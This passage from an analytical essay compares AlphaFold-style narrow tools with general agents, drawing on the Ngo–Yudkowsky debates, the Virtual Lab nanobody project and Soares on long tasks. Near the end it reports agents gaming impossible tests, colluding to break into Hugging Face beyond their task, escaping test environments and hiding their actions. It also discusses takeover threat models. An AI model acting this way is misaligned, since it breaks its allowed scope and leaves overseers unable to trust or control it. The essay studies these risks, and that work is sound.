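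Other economists are less sure that AlphaFold widened research. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compares proteins by how much of the chain AlphaFold predicts with high confidence. For proteins whose whole chain it predicts with high confidence, deposits of measured structures rose by 41%, and follow-up deposits on proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the newly solved proteins tended to be close relatives of ones already solved. Measurements of new shapes of a known protein, or of a protein bound to another molecule, became more common, while structures with an entirely new fold became rarer. Confident predictions are more common for proteins that scientists already understand well, so the result depends on how well the paper adjusts for that.

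Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, report something closer to the opposite. Across 245,396 measured structures, a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2's release, and the change was greatest for proteins with confident predictions. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on AlphaFold had about 50% higher odds of depositing a structure with a new fold. The disagreement is not yet settled, but some of it may come from different definitions of novelty, and some from comparing researchers in one case and proteins in another.

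The dispute matters for Ngo's expectation because the next generation of narrow tools will learn from whatever laboratories measure now. Yudkowsky had warned that a field can't make up for missing samples by training another system to produce them. If Mohnen and Gans are right, AlphaFold is increasing the data in parts of the archive that already had plenty. An individual laboratory has little reason to correct this, since it pays for a difficult measurement while most of the benefit goes to whoever trains the next model.

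*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) applies a measure of new and active ideas to structural biology papers from 2010 to 2025. It compares AlphaFold with cryo-electron microscopy, a technique for imaging frozen proteins that changed experiments across the whole field. Its likely explanation for the difference between the two is that AlphaFold produced new concepts only among a fairly small group of computational biologists. Elsewhere, AlphaFold revived ideas that researchers had nearly abandoned, because it solved structures that no other method could solve. This fits Yudkowsky's earlier claim that AlphaFold has no machinery for inventing concepts. It also fits Ngo's hope, since a tool that invents nothing can still restart stalled work.

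### The steps it did not speed up

Hill and Stein found no sign that AlphaFold had increased early drug research on proteins with previously unsolved structures. They used a public database of experiments that test whether small molecules bind to a protein, an early step in finding a drug. Up to 2024, such tests on these proteins had not increased relative to tests on proteins with solved structures. The estimate is imprecise because only about 1% of the proteins had any recorded tests and drug companies keep many of their results private, so a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed.

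Hill and Stein's preferred explanation is that a structure isn't enough to start a drug project. A company first wants evidence that the protein is involved in a disease, which takes experiments in cells and animals. Papers linking the unsolved proteins to disease did increase from about 2023, so the drug research may come later. Hill and Stein doubt the alternative explanation, that biologists had already solved every protein worth targeting. An American government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

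Drug development is also slow after a protein's structure is known. In 1989, scientists reported the structure of HIV-1 protease, an enzyme the virus needs to reproduce. Saquinavir, the first drug to block it, won approval in 1995, although regulators had hurried because of the AIDS epidemic. Even if AlphaFold had supplied the structure instantly, those six years would have remained.

Some people who favour building general agents argue that these agents will do far more for health than AlphaFold, because medical progress needs whole industries to develop, make and deliver treatments. In 1925, no amount of spending on medical research would have produced MRI scanners, because they depend on plants that liquefy helium on a large scale, which did not exist. An AI that can do many different jobs could help build such industries, while AlphaFold can help with only one step. They add that the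 same breadth makes general agents dangerous, so nobody can have the larger benefit without the larger risk.

The evidence on drug research supports the part of this argument about AlphaFold, but doesn't yet bear on the part about agents. Hill and Stein expect clinical trials to remain a severe bottleneck even if AI improves everything before them, and an agent that designs a trial brilliantly must still wait to see whether patients get better. The helium example also doesn't establish that usefulness and danger can't be separated. Helium plants need many kinds of labour, but different systems and people could do the different kinds. Drexler and those who expect agents to outcompete tools disagree about whether they could do it as cheaply as an agent.

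### A language model in charge of the tools

*The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), by Kyle Swanson, Wesley Wu and colleagues, documents in detail an attempt to let software choose and combine such tools. The system's agents are copies of GPT-4o, a general language model from OpenAI, each instructed to play a different specialist.

1. The researchers set the problem. They wanted antibodies, or the smaller antibody fragments called nanobodies, that would bind to a recent variant of the COVID-19 virus as well as to the original strain.
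2. An agent in the role of principal investigator picked its team, which included an immunologist and a computational biologist. Another agent acted as critic.
3. After discussion, the agents decided on nanobodies, and on modifying four that scientists had already described instead of inventing new ones.
4. They selected three existing programs and wrote code to use them. One was ESM, a model trained on protein sequences, which estimates how plausible a mutation is. Another was AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold that predicts how proteins fit together. The third, Rosetta, estimates how strongly they bind.
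5. The programs scored possible mutations, the best candidates went into another round, and the cycle repeated.
6. People made 92 of the designs in a laboratory and measured how well they bound to the virus's spike protein. Two showed improved binding to recent variants and still bound to the original.

The researchers chose the question, and the agents chose most of the plan and decided how to score designs on the computer. People ran the laboratory that tested whether the designs worked. AlphaFold received sequences and returned structures, just as it would have for a biologist working without a language model.

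Two successes out of 92 is a respectable result for a first round of designs, though binding in a laboratory doesn't show that a nanobody would protect a patient. The agents also had a lot of earlier work to build on. Scientists had studied the virus for years, the four starting nanobodies were already known, and GPT-4o could have learned about each of the three programs from published papers. The project shows that a language model can assemble a sensible plan from known parts, but not whether experienced protein designers would have made a better one.

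The fifth step comes closest to Ngo's prediction. Once the agents had set the scoring rule, three narrow programs ran the search without further judgement, much as the crystallography loop does. A person could have written the same rule, and many protein designers have written similar ones. The general model was useful for the few decisions made before the loop began, such as which approach to take and what to count as a good score.

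Ngo's main hope was for help with alignment. Some alignment research also has a score that someone can write down in advance. For example, a tool that searches for inputs on which a model misbehaves either finds them or doesn't. Narrow systems, or agents with narrow assignments, may do a lot of this work. But nobody has a measurement for checking whether a model that passes every such search can be trusted. An agent that did all the engineering for an alignment project but misjudged the result could leave people worse off than if they had done the work slowly themselves.

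### Yudkowsky's forecast about science papers

Yudkowsky was right that GPT-4, released in 2023, would not write sound science papers, and GPT-5 was not the bigger GPT-3 he had in mind. But he had also considered the possibility that, five years later, people would have found some way to get such papers out of shallow methods, and he thought a system that could write them would probably have learned something deep. Five years from that conversation is autumn 2026, so this forecast is now due.

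The condition has two halves, and the evidence for each is poor. The first is whether any system writes correct science papers. General language models do work on open problems in mathematics, but both men had expected mathematics to be shallower than science. In empirical science, people still chose the Virtual Lab's question and did the decisive test. A strict judge could say that the condition hasn't been met, while a more generous one would say it has, accepting a paper in which the agents made the plan and people only did the laboratory work.

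The second half of the question is whether such a system is deep, which papers alone can't settle. If a model writes a good paper, Yudkowsky can say its patterns have added up to depth, and someone who disagrees can say the paper needed less depth than he thought.

He knew about this difficulty. When GPT-3 did more than he expected, he took it partly as evidence that AI was advancing faster than he had thought, and partly as evidence that its task was shallower. The test on unfamiliar problems that he and Ngo had proposed could separate the two explanations. If a model writes correct papers on familiar problems but fails completely on slightly less familiar ones, then a system can do science without depth, and he was wrong. If its performance declines only slowly as the problems become less familiar, he was right that competence at science brings depth with it. Telling these outcomes apart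 would take hundreds of problems, graded by difficulty and by distance from earlier work.

Another of his intuitions is easier to check. He said it would be quite weird to spend a long time with AIs that hold humanlike conversations and are ambitious enough to run their own companies, yet are still not much good at science. Chatbots could converse fluently by about 2022, several years before anyone seriously claimed that a model could do research, so the gap between conversation and science was longer than he expected. But he was describing AIs that were also ambitious, and the early chatbots weren't, so he could fairly say that the combination he described never occurred.

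### Why this does not vindicate narrow tools

The Virtual Lab does not prove Ngo right, even though it combines narrow tools to do more than any of them could do alone. The agents could have replaced AlphaFold-Multimer with another, somewhat less accurate structure predictor, but without GPT-4o a person would have had to choose the approach, select the programs and write the scoring rule. The abilities that AlphaFold lacked in 2021 came from a general model trained on an enormous amount of human writing on all kinds of subjects, including people and how to persuade them.

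Ngo would probably not object, because his view also covered general systems that weren't capable of destroying the world. GPT-4o is such a system, and a team of its copies did useful science without taking control of anything. That supports the broader version of his view, but not the version people usually draw from AlphaFold, in which systems too specialised to be a threat do the research.

The limits on AlphaFold's knowledge and output do not restrain a system that uses AlphaFold and also reads the literature, writes code and sends orders to a laboratory. The safety of such a system depends on the general model at its centre and the restrictions its makers put on that model. Drexler could reasonably call the Virtual Lab a service because its assignment was bounded, but a longer project with a less definite goal would give the model more to decide. Ngo raised this problem in 2019, when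 he asked whether the overseer that combines Drexler's services would itself have to be a general agent.

Narrow tools can do some research without a general agent directing them, wherever people can specify in advance what counts as a better answer, as in fitting a structure to X-ray data or searching through mutations. In the five years since Ngo's prediction, biologists have found more such problems, and AlphaFold has helped with many of them. Someone has to notice when the measure of a better answer is itself in question, and so far that has been either a person or a general model that a person was checking.

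## Whether skill at research brings the pursuit of goals with it

A general model that can tell when a research plan is going wrong has to understand a lot about the world. Yudkowsky expects a model with enough of this skill to pursue goals of its own unless its makers work hard to prevent it. Ngo expects people to have very skilled systems with little agency for some time. Much of their first two conversations was about why the skill should bring goals with it.

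### Red cars and blue cars

When Ngo and Yudkowsky first talked, on 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky compared the problem to an AI that learns to drive red cars. Its developers never show it a blue one, but whatever it learns about steering and braking works in a blue car too. He thought the developers might manage to make the AI refuse to drive blue cars, but could not expect it to be unable to drive them just because they had left blue cars out of its training.

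He thought that the skills needed for research and for gaining power over people overlap in a similar way. Humans did not evolve to prove theorems, so they prove them with abilities that developed for other purposes, such as making stone tools and dealing with one another. He had made a similar argument against Hanson in 2008, when he pointed out that people design cars even though the brain has a visual cortex but no car-design cortex.

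A reader of the published transcript objected that the human case could not have turned out otherwise, because any species that proves theorems without having evolved to do so must rely on abilities it evolved for other purposes. People therefore show that one kind of mind combines the two skills, but this is weaker evidence about a machine that learns to prove theorems directly.

Yudkowsky also gave a reason that does not depend on human history. A hard problem contains many smaller ones, and training may find one set of patterns that solves them all before it finds a separate solution for each. He thought such patterns have to fit together, and gave the contrasting example of a trader who pays five apples for an object on Monday, sells it for two oranges on Tuesday and swaps each orange for an apple, losing three apples for nothing. Training that rewards results tends to remove habits like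 this, so the trained system looks more and more as if it weighs outcomes consistently. In his next conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky added that the brain is large but this consistency is simple, which is why it carried over from the savannah to the modern world.

AlphaFold's training also removed inconsistencies, but these were between distances within a predicted protein shape. The network doesn't make a series of decisions that could work against one another.

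Ngo suggested measuring the pressure towards general ability by asking how much extra reward an AI that designs nanomachines would get from starting to model humans, compared with getting better at engineering. Yudkowsky answered that humans became able to build nuclear power stations without ever being rewarded for it, as a by-product of evolution rewarding toolmaking and scheming. Ngo thought this happened only because people have to learn so much from scratch in every generation.

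AlphaFold scores about zero on Ngo's measure, because modelling biologists would not help it place atoms more accurately. Yudkowsky's answer also has little force here, since AlphaFold's skill did not generalise far, even to other problems involving proteins. DeepMind had to build a new version to predict how proteins bind to DNA and drugs, although this was partly because AlphaFold 2 had no way to represent those molecules.

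Yudkowsky accepted that somebody could in principle build a driver that can drive a red car but not a blue one. He claimed that the first successful driver ordinary training is likely to find would be able to drive both. The analogy makes this claim easy to understand but does little to support it, because red and blue cars differ only in paint, and the dispute is about whether research and the pursuit of power differ by much more.

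### The work and the system that does it

Yudkowsky compared a non-consequentialist planner to nonwet water. The comparison relied on his claim that consequentialism is a property of the work, whatever kind of system does it.

He had come to this view partly by writing an unpublished story about time travel, in which events had to unfold so that the traveller's journey caused itself. The people who built the time machine died because they would otherwise have stopped the journey, though no mind in the story planned their deaths.

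Yudkowsky later asked people to picture a broken time machine that prints whatever instructions will lead to the most paperclips. The machine has no desires, but its instructions may still get the operators killed if, left alive, they would switch it off and end up with fewer paperclips. In his view, the danger comes from a fact about the world, that killing the operators leads to more paperclips, and any sufficiently strong search for paperclips will find that fact.

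His more formal description was a search for an input whose result gets a high score. In symbols, which are not his, the search looks for the input x with the highest value of

S(R(x)),

where R(x) is the result of using x and S is the score for that result. Designing a protein has this form. The input is a sequence, the result is what the protein does in the body, and the score reflects what the designer wants. AlphaFold estimates part of R(x), the protein's shape, for a sequence that somebody else has chosen. It doesn't score the shape or look for a better sequence.

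The description is a little too broad, however, because a physicist could also call structure prediction a search, with an arrangement of atoms as the input and its energy as the score, where lower is better. But this score has nothing to do with what happens after someone reads the answer. Yudkowsky's other phrase for consequentialism, navigating paths through time, is better because it excludes this kind of search.

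Yudkowsky's time machine illustrates the difference. If it printed the true structure of any protein a biologist typed in, it would do AlphaFold's job perfectly, and its answers would not be chosen for their effect on the future. If it instead printed the sequence that would most reduce the number of people with a certain disease, it might print a protein that kills the patients. Predicting a structure is therefore not the kind of work he was worried about, and AlphaFold's success at it does not contradict him. Designing a protein can be that kind of work, although most design programs score only a local property, such as how tightly two molecules bind.

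### Cats and their visual cortex

Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo that the visual cortex mostly recognises patterns. He described it as having "the epistemic nature rather than the planning nature", meaning that it identifies what is there while the rest of the brain chooses actions. He added that no animal consists only of a visual cortex.

The cat as a whole is consequentialist because it catches mice from many starting positions. Ngo tried to locate the consequentialism between the part of the brain that sees the mouse and the part that moves the legs. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong way to look for it. When a cat misses a mouse, small adjustments happen all over its brain. On the next hunt, each adjusted part may respond without searching for anything, yet together the responses catch mice because earlier failures shaped them. Inspecting the neurons one at a time would reveal no consequentialism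 in any of them.

Yudkowsky therefore looked at which parts a failure changes. To the extent that a cat's failure to catch a mouse leaves its visual cortex unchanged, the visual cortex is outside the loop. AlphaFold is clearly outside the loop by this test, though neither man applied the test to it. Training adjusted the network when it put atoms in the wrong place and never when a drug failed in patients, so AlphaFold relates to a drug project roughly as the visual cortex relates to the cat. AlphaFold does try different arrangements of a difficult protein before settling on one, but this doesn't change the comparison, because Yudkowsky thought the higher visual areas probably also search through guesses about what they are seeing.

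By the same test, a structure predictor could lose this status if a company kept retraining it according to which of its predictions led to profitable drugs. The program would still output only coordinates, but retraining would preserve errors that happened to help sales, and the predictor would gradually become part of a loop that aims at profit.

### Producing plans and pursuing goals

Ngo answered by distinguishing between producing plans and pursuing goals. In his summary of 10 September, he defined consequentialism as having problem-solving skills and using them to choose actions that achieve goals, so a system that plans for imagined situations has only the skills.

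Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which such a planner becomes dangerous as soon as someone gives it the real situation. He wanted it to show that the danger lies in the structure of planning, though people look for it in whether a machine cares about reality. He also warned that a plan designed to corrupt the planner's imaginary operators might harm the real operators who read it.

Ngo then suggested that training could keep the harmful part of a plan small, for example by letting the planner output only a short outline. Yudkowsky compared this to brewing a potion with a good part and a bad part and hoping to keep only the good part. He argued that a machine that selects for paperclips has no separate category for manipulating people, which is one more output that leads to paperclips. Ngo agreed that the categories are not fundamental, but pointed out that people have fairly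 separate habits for moving about and for thinking, although nothing in nature requires the division.

Yudkowsky's thought experiment is a strong argument against acting on a planner's output without understanding it, but a weaker one against Ngo's distinction. A planner with no goals of its own has no reason to stop its users from rejecting the plan, so they have a chance to catch a mistake if they can recognise one.

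It also gives a rough way to measure how close a tool is to being an agent, by how much somebody would have to add to make it one. The planner needs only a description of the real world and a program that carries out the plan. AlphaFold would need a component that picks a goal, another that decides which proteins matter to that goal, and a laboratory that acts on the answers. AlphaFold processes real and invented proteins in the same way, so switching from invented proteins to real ones doesn't make it more dangerous.

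### Whether an engine has to choose

After MIRI published the conversation, a reader distinguished two ideas that Yudkowsky's word "consequentialist" seemed to cover. An "outcome pump" reliably brings about a result from many different starting points, as judged by an observer. A consequentialist, in the reader's narrower sense, predicts the consequences of its options and chooses by them, or did so at some point in its history. A competent consequentialist is an outcome pump, but an outcome pump may not be a consequentialist. Fires and black holes, for example, reliably produce certain results without considering options.

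Yudkowsky replied that he would rather set aside the narrower notion and discuss only powerful outcome pumps, because one should understand the work before the systems that do it. He added that a human in some particular situation may do such work without the dangerous behaviour, but he attributed this to details of human minds that a differently built system would not share.

The reader wondered whether the history of physics had gone the other way, with people arriving at the concept of work by thinking about engines. The history of the steam engine supports this idea. Nobody had yet built the kind of engine that Yudkowsky and the reader were discussing, so it was hard to know how much its inner workings could vary.

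Another reader noted that a program playing Pac-Man also affects the world, but the best possible way to play is harmless. On this view, the important question is when a system's subject comes to include people. AlphaFold would then be in the same category as the Pac-Man program, however accurate its predictions become.

### Blenders, GPT-2 and AlphaGo

In a 2022 discussion with Alexander about existing systems, Yudkowsky said that a blender may be very good at blending apples without having the goal of blending them. He would think differently of a blender that spat out oranges, climbed down from the counter and broke into the fridge for apples, and did so in several different houses. Reaching the same result from different starting points would be evidence that it had a goal.

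By this standard he thought GPT-2 was far less consequentialist than a human, though he admitted that nobody knew what went on inside it. He called the larger system that included GPT-2's training process sort of consequentialist, because training pushed towards one result whatever the network was like at the start. He considered AlphaGo more consequentialist because it searches through possible moves, but only about Go. It would not try to improve itself, because AlphaGo is not part of the game.

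AlphaFold fits beside GPT-2 in this scheme, with a goal-directed training process around a network that merely answers. Earlier in the same conversation, Alexander had asked about an AI trained to get achievements in the video game Minecraft, and Yudkowsky's reply had included the conditions under which ordinary training might safely produce a system that does what its makers want, even one with general ability:

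- the training environment matches the one where people will use the system
- the environment does not change
- nothing the system outputs in training can kill its operators or break the larger system
- the training score captures everything the makers want
- the system does not exceed human-level general intelligence

AlphaFold comes close to meeting all five conditions. Natural proteins outside its training set obey the same physics as those inside it, a misplaced atom during training harms nobody, and the measured structure captures most of what its makers wanted. Yudkowsky said that alignment is a problem because no known task that could save the world fits these conditions. Open-ended research fails at least two, because it leads an AI into situations it wasn't trained on and the AI's makers can't write down everything they want from it.

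### Long tasks and wanting

By late 2023, people were asking when those who had expected AI systems to be agents would admit that language models didn't seem to want anything. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) replied that the models also couldn't carry out large engineering projects or write a long series of books with careful foreshadowing, and that their lack of wants and their lack of these abilities were more or less the same fact.

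Soares used "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, which makes no claim about feelings. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He argued that any system pursuing a distant result in a complicated world will meet surprises, and can succeed only if it keeps returning to its target after each one. He compared such a system to a machine that removes wrenches from its own plans, and warned that it would treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle to remove.

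Yudkowsky also claimed that an AI's goal may not be the one its makers trained it for. Evolution shaped people to leave descendants, but they came to want good meals and admiring friends, and then invented birth control. Alexander had asked him about a child punished for stealing, who might learn either not to steal or not to get caught. Yudkowsky thought that children often learn honesty because they inherit machinery that helps them do so, and that an AI trained by current methods would lack it. He estimated the inherited part at about 7.5 megabytes, assuming that a tenth of the genome's 750 megabytes is functional and that a tenth of the functional part wires the brain.

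AlphaFold doesn't test Soares's main claim. Its task takes about a minute and involves no surprises, so neither side would expect AlphaFold to want anything. One reader accepted the argument for tasks that involve responding to events, but doubted that it applied to pure design work.

Christiano replied more generally that a system good at saying which action would produce the most of X may want nothing, because its user sets the goal and can ask about Y next and get an equally good answer. In his view, arguments about AI risk need a stronger kind of wanting, one that people can neither control nor test for. He thought Soares's wording made it easy to slide from the weak kind to the strong kind. He also thought that systems were already managing longer tasks, so their lack of strong wanting should count as evidence.

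Another participant defended Soares by citing his earlier argument that no adviser can write out a whole plan in advance when the world is complicated. If a project needs twenty experiments in a row, and each has ten possible results that call for different next steps, a complete plan has 10^20 branches. A scientist follows only one, thinking about each result as it comes in. An adviser must therefore either recommend putting such a thinker in charge or ask for every new result and say what to do next. In both cases, Soares had argued, the thinker is what people need to align.

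Christiano saw no reason why asking at every step should be worse than asking once. A related proposal was to have a person rate each hour of an AI's work by how sensible it looked, rather than by how the project turned out six months later. The AI might then learn only to take steps that a reviewer approves of. This could reduce the danger, but it could also make the AI perform worse wherever the reviewer's judgement is worse than its own.

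The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A language model may want nothing, while a program that keeps asking it for the next step towards a goal does want that goal in the behaviourist sense. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, in a later review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, thought the link between long tasks and wanting was sound but obvious. Safety researchers worry about systems that pursue goals for a long time, and investors complain that this ability is missing, so every success in fixing the complaint makes the worry worse. But he listed three ways to avoid the danger. An AI might want to finish a task but want even more strongly to act with integrity. Its makers might shape what it wants so that it never finds betraying them attractive. Or people might keep humans in the loop and not build such systems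 at all.

The first of these resembles an idea Ngo raised in 2021, that a mind could have obedience as its rough goal, about as strongly as people have an instinct to survive. Yudkowsky asked whether he meant as strongly as people have an instinct to maximise their descendants.

### Agents that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI agents, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices.

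The agents were taking cybersecurity tests, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 cooperated in cheating, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), and their attack on Hugging Face grew out of an effort to learn how to fool the automated grader. One agent acted as coordinator without being assigned the role. Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek news report, says that 688 agents took part in the attack. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their test but, with few exceptions, joined in anyway.

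This is close to what Soares described. The agents faced a test they could not pass honestly and found a way round it that no one had intended. Some did work that would help other agents but not their own result, so their behaviour went beyond the immediate task. Whether they had any lasting aim is less clear. Most of what they did helped them pass the tests, and training that rewards finished tasks could produce the cooperation as a useful habit. Cotra nevertheless judged the episode more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

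The details call for caution. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI limited the investigation to one week of the two-month episode. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to analyse it. Wijk said the model often accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily. The broad outline is more certain, since OpenAI itself called the episode the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

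The incident was not isolated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says that METR had already documented 44 incidents, across several major developers, in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments, and others made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

### Why AlphaFold is a poor control

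It is hard to describe how a similar incident could happen with AlphaFold. The program can't send a message, open a file or learn that a test exists. The most it could do to mislead a grader is give a wrong structure with high confidence. But AlphaFold differs from the agents in too many ways for this contrast to explain much.

| System | Main training material | What training rewarded | Possible outputs |
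|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein sequences and structures | Atoms in the right places | Coordinates and confidence scores |
| GPT-3 | Human writing | Predicting the next word | Text |
| AlphaZero | Games against itself | Winning | Moves in a game |
| OpenAI's agents | Human writing and practice tasks | Predicting text, then success at tasks | Text, programs and messages to other computers |

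Any of these differences could matter. Human writing contains many examples of cheating, conspiracy and loyalty to a group, so agents might act out patterns they had read about. Rewards for success could teach a system to look for gaps in the test. Tools may simply let a system do what others could only write about. GPT-3 was trained on human writing but had no tools or rewards for success, while AlphaZero had only the rewards. Both were harmless, which suggests that the danger comes from a combination. But both were also much less capable than the agents of 2026, which might explain their harmlessness just as well.

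AlphaFold's safety does not come from its subject matter, because a general agent can misbehave while working on proteins. Newsbeast reports that, according to OpenAI, its agents had also cheated on tests outside cybersecurity, including one that involved a protein database. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the motives of AI agents, took this as a sign that the problem might go deeper than hacking.

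Separating the other causes would require changing one thing at a time. For instance, investigators could give the same impossible test, with the same tools, to a version of the model from before its reward training. If that version also looked for a way round the test, the rewards would not be the main cause. METR treats the role of reinforcement learning as an open question and has asked for the access such experiments would need, including permission for outside experts to run the models and analyse their training data.

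Until someone does this, the incidents support Yudkowsky's forecast better than they support his explanation. He predicted that the first systems with broad problem-solving skill would tend to pursue outcomes their makers had not chosen, and by 2026 some of them did. His explanation was that the skill itself requires a structure that leads to this behavior. But developers had also trained these systems to finish tasks on their own, because customers pay for that. People who think goals come from capability and people who think, like Drexler, that they come from design choices would both have expected such agents to behave this way.
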